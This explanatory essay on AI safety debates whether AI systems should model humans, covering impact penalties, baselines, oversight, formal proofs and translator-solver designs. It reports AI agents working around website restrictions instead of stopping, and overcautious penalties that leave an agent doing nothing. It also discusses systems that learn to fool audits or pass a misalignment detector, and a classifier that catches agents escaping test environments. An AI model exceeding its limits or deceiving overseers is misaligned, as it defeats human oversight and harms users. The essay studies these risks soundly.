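A designer has to write the list of features that an agent may ask about and choose the distance that makes two plans count as different, the baseline for measuring side effects and the weight of the penalty. The ugly duckling theorem rules out a neutral choice of distance, and a designer who chooses well draws on knowledge of what people care about. For example, a designer has a disk agent check for backups because people mind losing the only copy of a file. The agent then protects such files, although no part of it predicts what anyone wants. A critic could object that the designer has still built a human model, just in advance.

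### How much information does the choice take?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection with Kumar and Garrabrant in terms of information. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and people want only a few. Picking out the wanted behaviour takes information, which Shah measures in bits. Each bit halves the remaining possibilities.

The disk example is small enough to show the whole calculation. A rule that narrows n equally likely plans to m supplies log₂(n / m) bits, using the same logarithm as task specificity.

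| What narrows the choice | Plans left | Bits supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 16 | 0 |
| The request to get below 90% | 13 | 0.3 |
| The default of making only recoverable changes | 5 | 1.4 |
| Dropping needless actions | 2 | 1.3 |
| The owner's answer to one question | 1 | 1.0 |

Choosing among the 13 plans that meet the request takes about 3.7 bits of information, and the recoverability default supplies 1.4 of them. Dropping needless actions leaves two plans, so the agent can settle the choice by asking whether to compress the logs or delete the cache and the program files.

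Shah counts a general preference for low impact as a relatively small number of bits, which fits the table. On this argument, the most useful systems will obtain and correctly interpret the most bits about what people want. A system with that much information understands people well enough to model them, so avoiding human models limits how useful a system can be.

The inference from information to understanding fails in the disk example. The agent gets its last bit of information by asking, and storing the answer doesn't help it predict what the owner will say next time. The inference is more convincing for large tasks, because nobody can answer questions about thousands of separate points, and a system that settles them itself has to predict what people want.

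The disk task is small only because a designer listed four actions. Suppose the disk holds 12 drafts, 40 log files and 3,000 cache files. An agent that could treat each file separately would face 3,052 yes-or-no choices, not counting the program files. Grouping those files into three actions leaves three choices, so the list supplies hundreds of times as much information as everything in the table.

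Much of that information is about software, since the files in a cache belong together regardless of what anyone wants. But the designer also leaves uploading the drafts to a stranger's computer and deleting the originals off the list, because of what people want. The same is true of the random goals in attainable utility preservation. They carry no information about people, but they concern the contents of a small grid, which a designer chose.

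Counting bits doesn't separate facts about software from facts about people or show which bits matter. The 1.4 bits from the default rule out all eight plans that destroy the thesis, while the last bit only distinguishes between two plans that most owners would accept.

### Neutral, safe and useful

Shah also doubts that an impact measure can simultaneously be neutral about human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the AI system able to do useful work. Meeting two of these aims is easier. Suppose a task can earn a reward of at most 1, and the agent loses 2 for taking any action. This penalty is neutral and prevents any harm the agent could do by acting, but the agent does nothing useful because it never acts. A penalty of zero is neutral and leaves the agent useful, but it prevents nothing. A penalty designed around the outcomes people fear might be safe and useful, but it isn't neutral.

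The first penalty selects doing nothing from the disk's 16 combinations, as if the penalty carried all 4 bits of information. Shah worries that strong impact measures will generally lead a system to treat a small amount of information as a complete answer in this way.

Krakovna's relative reachability measure was meant to need no list of values, but in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP she largely agreed that a measure can't be both neutral and useful. She gave an example from the safety researcher Stuart Armstrong in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water is ordinary, but the spill matters if the water is special in some way, so the agent needs some information about people's preferences to tell the two cases apart. The host, Daniel Filan, compared a butterfly whose wingbeat changes all the weather a year later with somebody who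 deliberately steers a hurricane into a city. Both change the world a great deal, but only the second should count as a side effect.

These examples make the claim plausible but don't prove it. The claim is also weaker for a system that can ask questions. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, suggest that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask the designer for feedback, instead of being subtracted from its reward. An overcautious measure would then lead to an unnecessary question instead of blocking the task. The measure still has to be selective, because almost any action changes something in a chaotic environment, and a system that asked about every change would be as useless as one that never acted.

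### Where values enter a penalty

To make a measure selective, somebody has to decide which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system gets a reward for production and a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions produce equally fast, but one releases a tonne of poison and the other releases ten tonnes of oxygen. Any positive weight on the penalty favours the poison, and a very high weight shuts the plant down. No choice of weight makes the system prefer the harmless reaction, so somebody has to build the difference between poison and oxygen into the measure.

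The choice of baseline can depend on what a task is for. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. People want the agent to undo this effect by closing the door. But if the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, they don't want it to undo the rescue by putting the vase back. Opening the door is only a means to the shopping, whereas saving the vase is the reason for the task. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo both effects. The stepwise baseline doesn't encourage it to undo either one, because the agent has already received the penalty for opening the door.

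The disk agent would face the same problem if it had to stop the program that writes the logs before compressing them. Afterward it should restart the program but leave the logs compressed. Lindner and colleagues propose a causal diagram for such cases. The agent would leave in place the effects that follow from reaching the goal and could undo its others. The diagram describes the world, but someone still has to mark the goal on it, and many tasks have no single goal state.

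Turner and colleagues loosely describe the weight λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the stated reward might be. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent behaves as they want. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be narrow, so lowering λ by a fixed step may skip that range and turn an agent that does nothing into one that does harm. Tuning λ this way also makes its value depend on the designer's judgement of good behaviour.

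Krakovna doesn't think it matters much whether a measure is neutral. She told AXRP that preferences could enter through the features it uses or the weights on different states. Her tentative reason for still building an impact measure, instead of learning people's values directly, was that a separate penalty for impact may be easier to interpret, even if designers learn parts of it from people.

### Why leaving things alone often works

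A rule to change as little as possible doesn't mention people, but it often works because they have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that a robot can therefore treat those surroundings as evidence of what people want. For example, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot that can reach its goal over a paved path or a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

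Shah and colleagues built a method that makes such inferences. The robot observes only s₀, the state of the world when it starts. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting there for some time, usually choosing actions that serve her goals. For each set of goals θ that Alice might have, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts τ that would have led to what it sees:

p(s₀ | θ) = sum of p(τ | θ) over every past τ that ends in s₀

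The robot then adopts the θ that makes s₀ most likely and combines it with the task it received. This method plainly uses a model of the human, Alice. Shah and colleagues compared it with two penalties that don't, in gridworlds where the stated task left something out.

| Situation | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | Inference about Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands in the robot's path | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase |
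| A toy train moves around a track | Breaks the train to keep it in place | Leaves the train alone | Leaves the train alone |
| The train will stop without a new battery | Lets the train stop | Lets the train stop | Supplies the battery |
| A vase stands where Alice had no reason to go | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase | Breaks the vase |

In the battery test, Alice had already used one battery to keep the train running, so the robot could infer that she wanted it to run. A simple default misses this inference, and both penalties treated using another battery as a side effect.

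In the last test, leaving things alone worked better than modeling Alice. She never went near the vase, so the intact vase gave the robot no evidence about whether she cared about it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it had to consider pasts in which she could have broken the vase, and it then avoided the vase.

The survival of the drafts on the disk is good evidence that they matter if the owner has cleared the disk several times and kept them each time, but almost no evidence if the owner has never cleared it. A rule against irreversible changes protects the drafts in both cases.

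A rule to leave things alone would also protect what nobody chose to keep. Shah and colleagues note that people need oxygen in the atmosphere but didn't put it there, so their method wouldn't infer that anyone wants it. The rule would preserve the oxygen anyway. It depends on the present state being good, whether or not people made it so.

The rule fails where that condition doesn't hold, or where keeping things as they are takes work, as with the train. A request is a sign that its author wants something to change. Shah and colleagues found that inferred goals tend to favour the status quo and so conflict with the task, and a conservative default has the same problem. The owner of a disk that is 96% full wants more free space, but probably also wants to keep most of what is on it.

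A default therefore benefits from people's past choices, but that doesn't mean it models people. The information is on the disk, and the rule doesn't extract it. If a faulty program had filled the disk with irreplaceable junk, the rule would protect the junk as much as the thesis. A system that inferred the owner's wishes would try to treat the two differently.

However, a more capable system might extract the information. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, trained simulated robots to reproduce a specific skill after seeing a single state that the skill had produced. Kumar and Garrabrant concede a similar point, which they call implicit human models. A transit system is for people, so it is hard to specify the task without describing them. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers, and keeping human writing out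 of a system's training doesn't remove it.

### Information written once and information inferred each time

Kumar and Garrabrant can accept that these methods contain information about people and still defend them, because some kinds of information do more harm than others. *Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes what people want from how they evaluate what they get, such as by taking a quick look and approving it. The danger to audits comes from information of the second kind. An agent that prefers recoverable changes has information about what people want, which doesn't help it get a bad plan past an inspection, but one that estimates which folders the owner still opens has information about what the inspection will miss.

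The second part of the defence is about when the information has its effect. Kumar and Garrabrant call the system's own search "in-loop optimization" and the engineers' few rounds of debugging "outer-loop optimization". In-loop optimization selects more strongly for results that fool people, as with the transit designs.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a numerical example of a similar contrast. Suppose developers have 100 ideas for training an AI system, and ten of them would produce a system with the goals the developers intend. Nine of these ten good systems would pass the developers' test, but so would nine of the 90 bad ones. If the developers try ideas at random and keep the first system that passes, it has a 50% chance of being good, because half of the 18 that would pass are good. If they instead train each system to pass the test, and a system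 can easily learn to pass without becoming good, the bad systems will learn to pass too. The chance that the system they keep is good then probably falls to about 10%, the share of good ideas at the start.

A designer who tries a few penalty weights and keeps one that gives sensible plans is roughly following the first procedure. An agent that searches for the plan its owner is most likely to approve is closer to the second. Real development falls between the two, because designers use each result to decide what to try next, and after enough rounds they too can end up selecting for plans that merely look sensible. The first procedure also needs a good test and enough good candidates. If only one idea in 100 is good, and a good idea is just twice as likely to pass as a bad one, passing raises the chance that an idea is good from 1% to about 2%.

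This can let in very little information. When Krakovna and colleagues chose among eight penalty weights, their choice could carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits from their hidden score to the agent. More information came in through the design of the measure, since Krakovna told AXRP that she had used small test worlds to make sure relative reachability matched her intuitions. But she did this before the agent started work, and nothing the agent does later can get more information from her.

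People can also inspect rules they have written. The rules for the disk would fit on a page: make only recoverable changes, drop needless actions, and ask when more than one plan is left. An auditor can read them, see that they don't forbid copying the thesis to a public website, and check every plan for that. This weakness doesn't change after the auditor finds it. If an agent models its owner, its weaknesses depend on what it predicts the owner will overlook, so they are likely to be where the owner doesn't check.

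This defence is limited because a planner can still search for ways around a fixed rule, even though the rule doesn't adapt to its auditors. A planner with a reason to spread the thesis would find the public website with or without information about people. The auditor's only advantage is that a planner without that information wouldn't also choose plans for how innocent they look.

The defence also doesn't cover everything that is fixed in advance. A language model that translates requests may not change while it works, but nobody can read its contents as a list of rules, and its training may have rewarded answers that people approved of. The same is true of penalty weights learned from human feedback. In both cases the in-loop optimization happened during training, and freezing the result afterward doesn't undo it.

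### What is left of the two readings

The weak reading forbids only guesses about this particular author, so it allows the built-in choices. A designer makes them before the author appears, and the same request on the same disk produces the same flags whoever sends it. The choices do reflect the designer's picture of a typical owner, which can harm owners who don't fit it. For example, the default treats compressing logs as harmless, even when the owner's logs are evidence in a lawsuit. But the owner can read the rule and object to it, which is harder with a guess that the agent never mentions.

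The strict reading, which allows no human model at all, is harder to maintain. *Thoughts on Human Models* treats whether to model people as a yes-or-no choice that designers should make early. But it also acknowledges that tasks leak information about their designers. The choice is therefore a matter of degree, because a system with no information about people would have no task. Designers can aim for a system whose only information about people is what someone wrote down, with nothing about how people check results.

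A logic solver with a handwritten list of actions and a rule about backups can meet that standard. It also keeps most of the protection against manipulation, because the information that people value recoverable files is of little use for deceiving them.

The standard becomes harder to meet as tasks grow. A designer can write four actions and a few rules for one disk, but an agent that manages all of a company's computers would need to be told about customer records, legal holds, staff on leave and much else. Eventually the list would be too long for anyone to write or check, so designers would have to learn it from data about people, and Shah's argument would then apply in full.

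## What is gained and lost compared with inferring what the author meant?

An agent that infers intent can clear the disk without asking the owner. It finds a folder of thesis drafts, assumes the owner would hate to lose them, compresses the logs and reports that the disk is 89% full. An agent that makes no such guess has to ask, or rely on a rule about irreversible changes. The first agent would usually be right, and it would take up less of the owner's time.

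The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll Publish “Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them”* (2019) reports that even a naive model of human players significantly improved agents' results in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. Agents that learn only by playing with copies of themselves have beaten expert humans at Go, where an opponent's mistakes help the agent, but in Overcooked a partner's mistakes hurt both players. The agents had no way to ask their partners anything, so the experiment compares modeling people with ignoring them, not with asking them.

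### When is a guess worth the risk?

Suppose a question costs the owner c minutes, a wrong guess costs L minutes, and the agent guesses right with probability q. On average, guessing is cheaper than asking when:

(1 − q) × L < c

If a question takes one minute and rewriting the thesis would take 1,000 hours, the agent should guess only if its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 60,000. But if a badly chosen name for the compressed logs would waste ten seconds of the owner's time, the agent should never ask about it, because even a certain mistake would take less time than the question.

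An agent with a good model of the owner can estimate q and L, so it asks about the thesis and not about the file name. An agent without one has to use something else to decide when to ask, such as whether it can undo the change. By that test, it will ask before deleting junk files it can't recover, but it won't ask before compressing logs that a court wants unaltered, because it can undo the compression.

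A bad model of the author can be worse than none. If an agent estimates its chance of error at 1 in 100,000 when the real chance is 1 in 100, it skips the question about the thesis. This saves the owner one minute but loses them 600 minutes on average.

Current models don't seem to judge this well. In AM-Bench, agents given unclear constraints often broke them without any visible sign of trouble. In MT-InfoSeek, many of Gemini-3-Flash's right answers to logic puzzles were guesses, which could be told apart from its other right answers only by checking what the model had asked. Both benchmarks show how often language models guess when they could ask, but neither tests a system that doesn't model people.

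People also fill gaps by guessing what an author knew. Axiom Math, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, ran its proof-checking system on a 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. The system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, called his colleagues. According to QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), their reaction was "Aumann knows this". They may well have been right, but readers who trust an author this way have little reason to look for a missing step.

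The two approaches also differ in how much harm a bug can do. *Thoughts on Human Models* considers a programming error that reverses the sign of a system's objective. With this bug, a puzzle solver would avoid solving puzzles, but a system with an accurate model of what people value would pursue the outcomes they least want.

### Oversight needs a human model too

Scott Garrabrant and Shah discussed these risks in February 2021, and Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Garrabrant's strongest reason for avoiding human models had changed since his essay with Kumar. He was now most concerned with whether someone who looks inside a system can tell acceptable thinking from unacceptable thinking.

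Garrabrant thought that with 20 years of hard work, researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system models people to help them or to manipulate them. If developers forbid all thinking about people, an inspector might be able to check whether a system complies.

Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He also thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, not on who trains it. A system that does physics needs little information about people, even if people provide the feedback, while one that does marketing needs a lot.

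Garrabrant's reply changed Shah's mind on one point. Feedback on results can be almost independent of people, since a bridge design either holds the load or doesn't. But overseers who want safe reasoning also have to give feedback on how the system reached its answer. That feedback carries information about the overseers, which a system trained on it will pick up. Shah guessed that such feedback might multiply a physics system's information about people by ten, a number he said he had made up, but add only about 1% to a sales system's.

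Avoiding human models makes the system harder to oversee. If nobody gives feedback on how the system reasons, training has to search for ways of reasoning and keep whatever gets the right results, so the system may end up thinking in a way that nobody understands. If people do give that feedback, the system learns about them and could use what it learns to deceive them.

Garrabrant saw these as two kinds of risk and wanted researchers to work on both, since few were trying to avoid human models. Shah thought the approach that relies on human oversight was more than 100 times as likely to work. He also expected avoiding human models to offer less protection as systems improved. A system somewhat smarter than people would struggle to deceive them if it had never studied them, but a far more capable one might seek more resources, learn about people quickly and then act against them. Garrabrant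 agreed that nobody should rely on this protection forever.

The dilemma applies to systems that learn how to reason. A handwritten solver doesn't need feedback on its process, because its process is a program that people can read. The solver in the disk example therefore avoids both risks, but it can do far less than the systems Garrabrant and Shah had in mind.

### Who can afford a less useful system?

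In his reply to Kumar and Garrabrant, Shah granted that developers could probably build AI systems without human models, but he doubted that they would choose to, because he expected such systems to be less useful. He thought developers could give up that performance if either the world coordinated strongly enough to hold everyone back, or one developer got so far ahead that it could stop at a safe point and prevent others from going further.

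A reader of the dialogue raised a similar worry, asking why companies would use these methods instead of whatever gives the best results fastest and most cheaply. Shah answered that he and Garrabrant both knew about these incentives and probably agreed on how strong they were. He imagined Garrabrant would say that every plan includes some hard step.

The argument for guessing is strongest for general assistants. A product that guesses feels faster than one that asks, and most customers will never see its worst mistakes. The argument is weaker where the buyer pays for reliability, as a hospital does when it buys a dialysis machine. Developers can also vary the policy by task, so that an agent guesses at file names but asks before it deletes the only copy of something.

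Shah himself favoured steering AI toward tasks that need little modeling of people, such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing.

### Mathematics as the best case

Formal mathematics needs even less information about people. Mathematicians can state a problem in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, nobody has to ask what the person who set the problem meant.

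In August 2026, dozens of agents running a Claude model proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other mathematics, though they sometimes commented on priorities. After 11 days the agents had about 13 million lines of Lean that depend only on the language's three standard axioms.

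Two months later, Axiom Math published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines.

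These results show how far AI agents can get when the task is fully specified. They don't show that a system that doesn't model humans could have done the same, because language models produced them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the model behind its proof as general-purpose. This fits Shah's expectation in the dialogue that it would usually be easier for a system to learn reasoning from people than to discover it from scratch. Garrabrant had hoped that a system might learn mathematics through something like self-play.

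People also still had to make sure that the formal statements matched the intended meaning. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because a separate tool confirmed that the final statement matched a reference file, and the agents' code also derives the version in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. A badly chosen definition in the middle of the proof therefore couldn't weaken the result.

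The agents made mistakes in the intermediate steps. On the last day, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The agent that had approved it rechecked it and found part of it false as written, because it omitted the condition that certain maps respect the group operation. A missing condition can delay a proof, but the kernel rejects any attempted proof of a false lemma. An agent clearing a disk has no such protection if its translation of the request leaves out a condition.

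Checking the statement is harder when the problem is complicated. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version matched the problem, and 15 days after the announcement they said they were satisfied. They could confirm what the model had proved without fully following how. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying of the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

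Checking the logic can be much faster. In November 2026, a researcher at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean confirmed it the next day. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, new problems likewise get a careful review before they join the list, while software verifies the solutions.

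A reviewer has to look for definitions that are too loose. For example, the classification of finite simple groups states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the definition of one entry admitted extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove. The proof assistant's kernel would still accept the proof, so someone who knows the subject has to read the list.

Even the one-line goal for Fermat's Last Theorem didn't specify how readable the proof should be. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what might keep the proof out of Mathlib. Claude answered that more than 900 of its files exceeded Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, compared with two in Mathlib itself. Roughly two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeated one from another file word for word, and the published code had no comments. None of this violates the goal. An agent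 that guessed what mathematicians would want to do with the proof might have written a tidier one, while an agent that doesn't guess would have needed to ask or be given Mathlib's rules in the task.

### When an agent should have stopped

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude agents had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases because they worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A rule to stop and report whenever a restriction blocks the next step could have helped, and the agents could have followed it without estimating what a person wanted.

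Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard of this sort. A classifier checks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not flag an agent that was allowed online and got around a limit on an ordinary website.

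A stop rule also has to recognise restrictions, because an agent that stops at every error will finish very little. Web servers use different codes for "forbidden" and "timed out", so an agent could stop at the first and retry after the second. Other limits exist only in words, such as a site's terms of use, and the agent needs a language model to understand them.

The October cases aren't evidence that inferring intent caused the problem. An agent might work around a restriction because it wrongly believes its user would approve. It might also pursue the stated goal and give the restriction no weight, without inferring anyone's intent. In that case, a better model of the person might have prevented the action, since people who set a limit usually want it respected.

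### A translator that models people and a solver that doesn't

A hybrid system is meant to keep the benefits of both approaches. One component turns the request into a formal task, and a separate solver works only from that task.

Companies that do formal mathematics already use part of this design. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give Axiom's AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language. A model translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. Another company, Harmonic, similarly translated problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and had Lean check its system's solutions. The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025) quotes Harmonic's promise of a "machine-checkable guarantee of correctness". Lean checks the solution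 against the formal version of the problem, so the guarantee doesn't cover the translation.

In AxiomProver, the same model translates the problem and searches for the proof, so only the checker works without a human model. A stricter hybrid would also keep the language model out of the search. For the disk, the translator could send the solver this task:

| Item | Space freed | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
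| 1 | 7 GB | No |
| 2 | 7 GB | Yes |
| 3 | 4 GB | Yes |
| 4 | 5 GB | Yes |

The goal is to free more than 6 GB using only reversible actions. The solver has no information about which item is the thesis or whether anyone will inspect the result, so it can't favour a plan for looking good. This protects the search, where Kumar and Garrabrant thought selection for approval would be strongest. Developers can test the separation by swapping the names "drafts" and "logs" in the original files while keeping each item's size and reversibility the same. The solver should still choose the same numbered items, whereas a language model in its place might choose differently if it could see the names.

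Information about people can still reach the solver through the task. Suppose the owner adds "and don't annoy me". The translator might include the date the owner last opened each folder and tell the solver to prefer the oldest dates. The solver would then look for the losses the owner is least likely to notice, even though it has no concept of an owner. A reviewer could catch this in a table with four rows, but probably not in one with 40,000.

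Sending the solver's results back to the translator can also cause a leak. When the solver finds no plan, it makes sense to let the translator try another formalization. But if the translator keeps rewriting the task until the owner accepts the result, the two components together select for approval, even though the solver alone can't. Designers can limit this by letting the translator change the task only when the owner answers a question or corrects an error.

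Modeling its readers can help an agent explain a result accurately. On the evening the Fermat proof was finished, someone on the team asked in a chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. An independent check was still pending, so one of the agents reasoned that its reply needed a precise caveat to keep colleagues from concluding too much. An agent could use the same ability to make a bad plan sound harmless. For the disk, a fixed form listing each action, the space it frees and whether it can be undone would make that harder.

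The translator will often have a good guess that the solver lacks, for example that the owner wants to keep the thesis. If the translator silently adds a rule to protect the drafts, the system is inferring intent again. It could instead add the rule as a separate line marked "assumed, not in the request", which the owner can delete before the solver starts. The owner would get most of the convenience of a guess and could still see that it was a guess. But a translator that has learned which assumptions people accept may offer those first, so the lines that most need checking could be the ones that look most reasonable.
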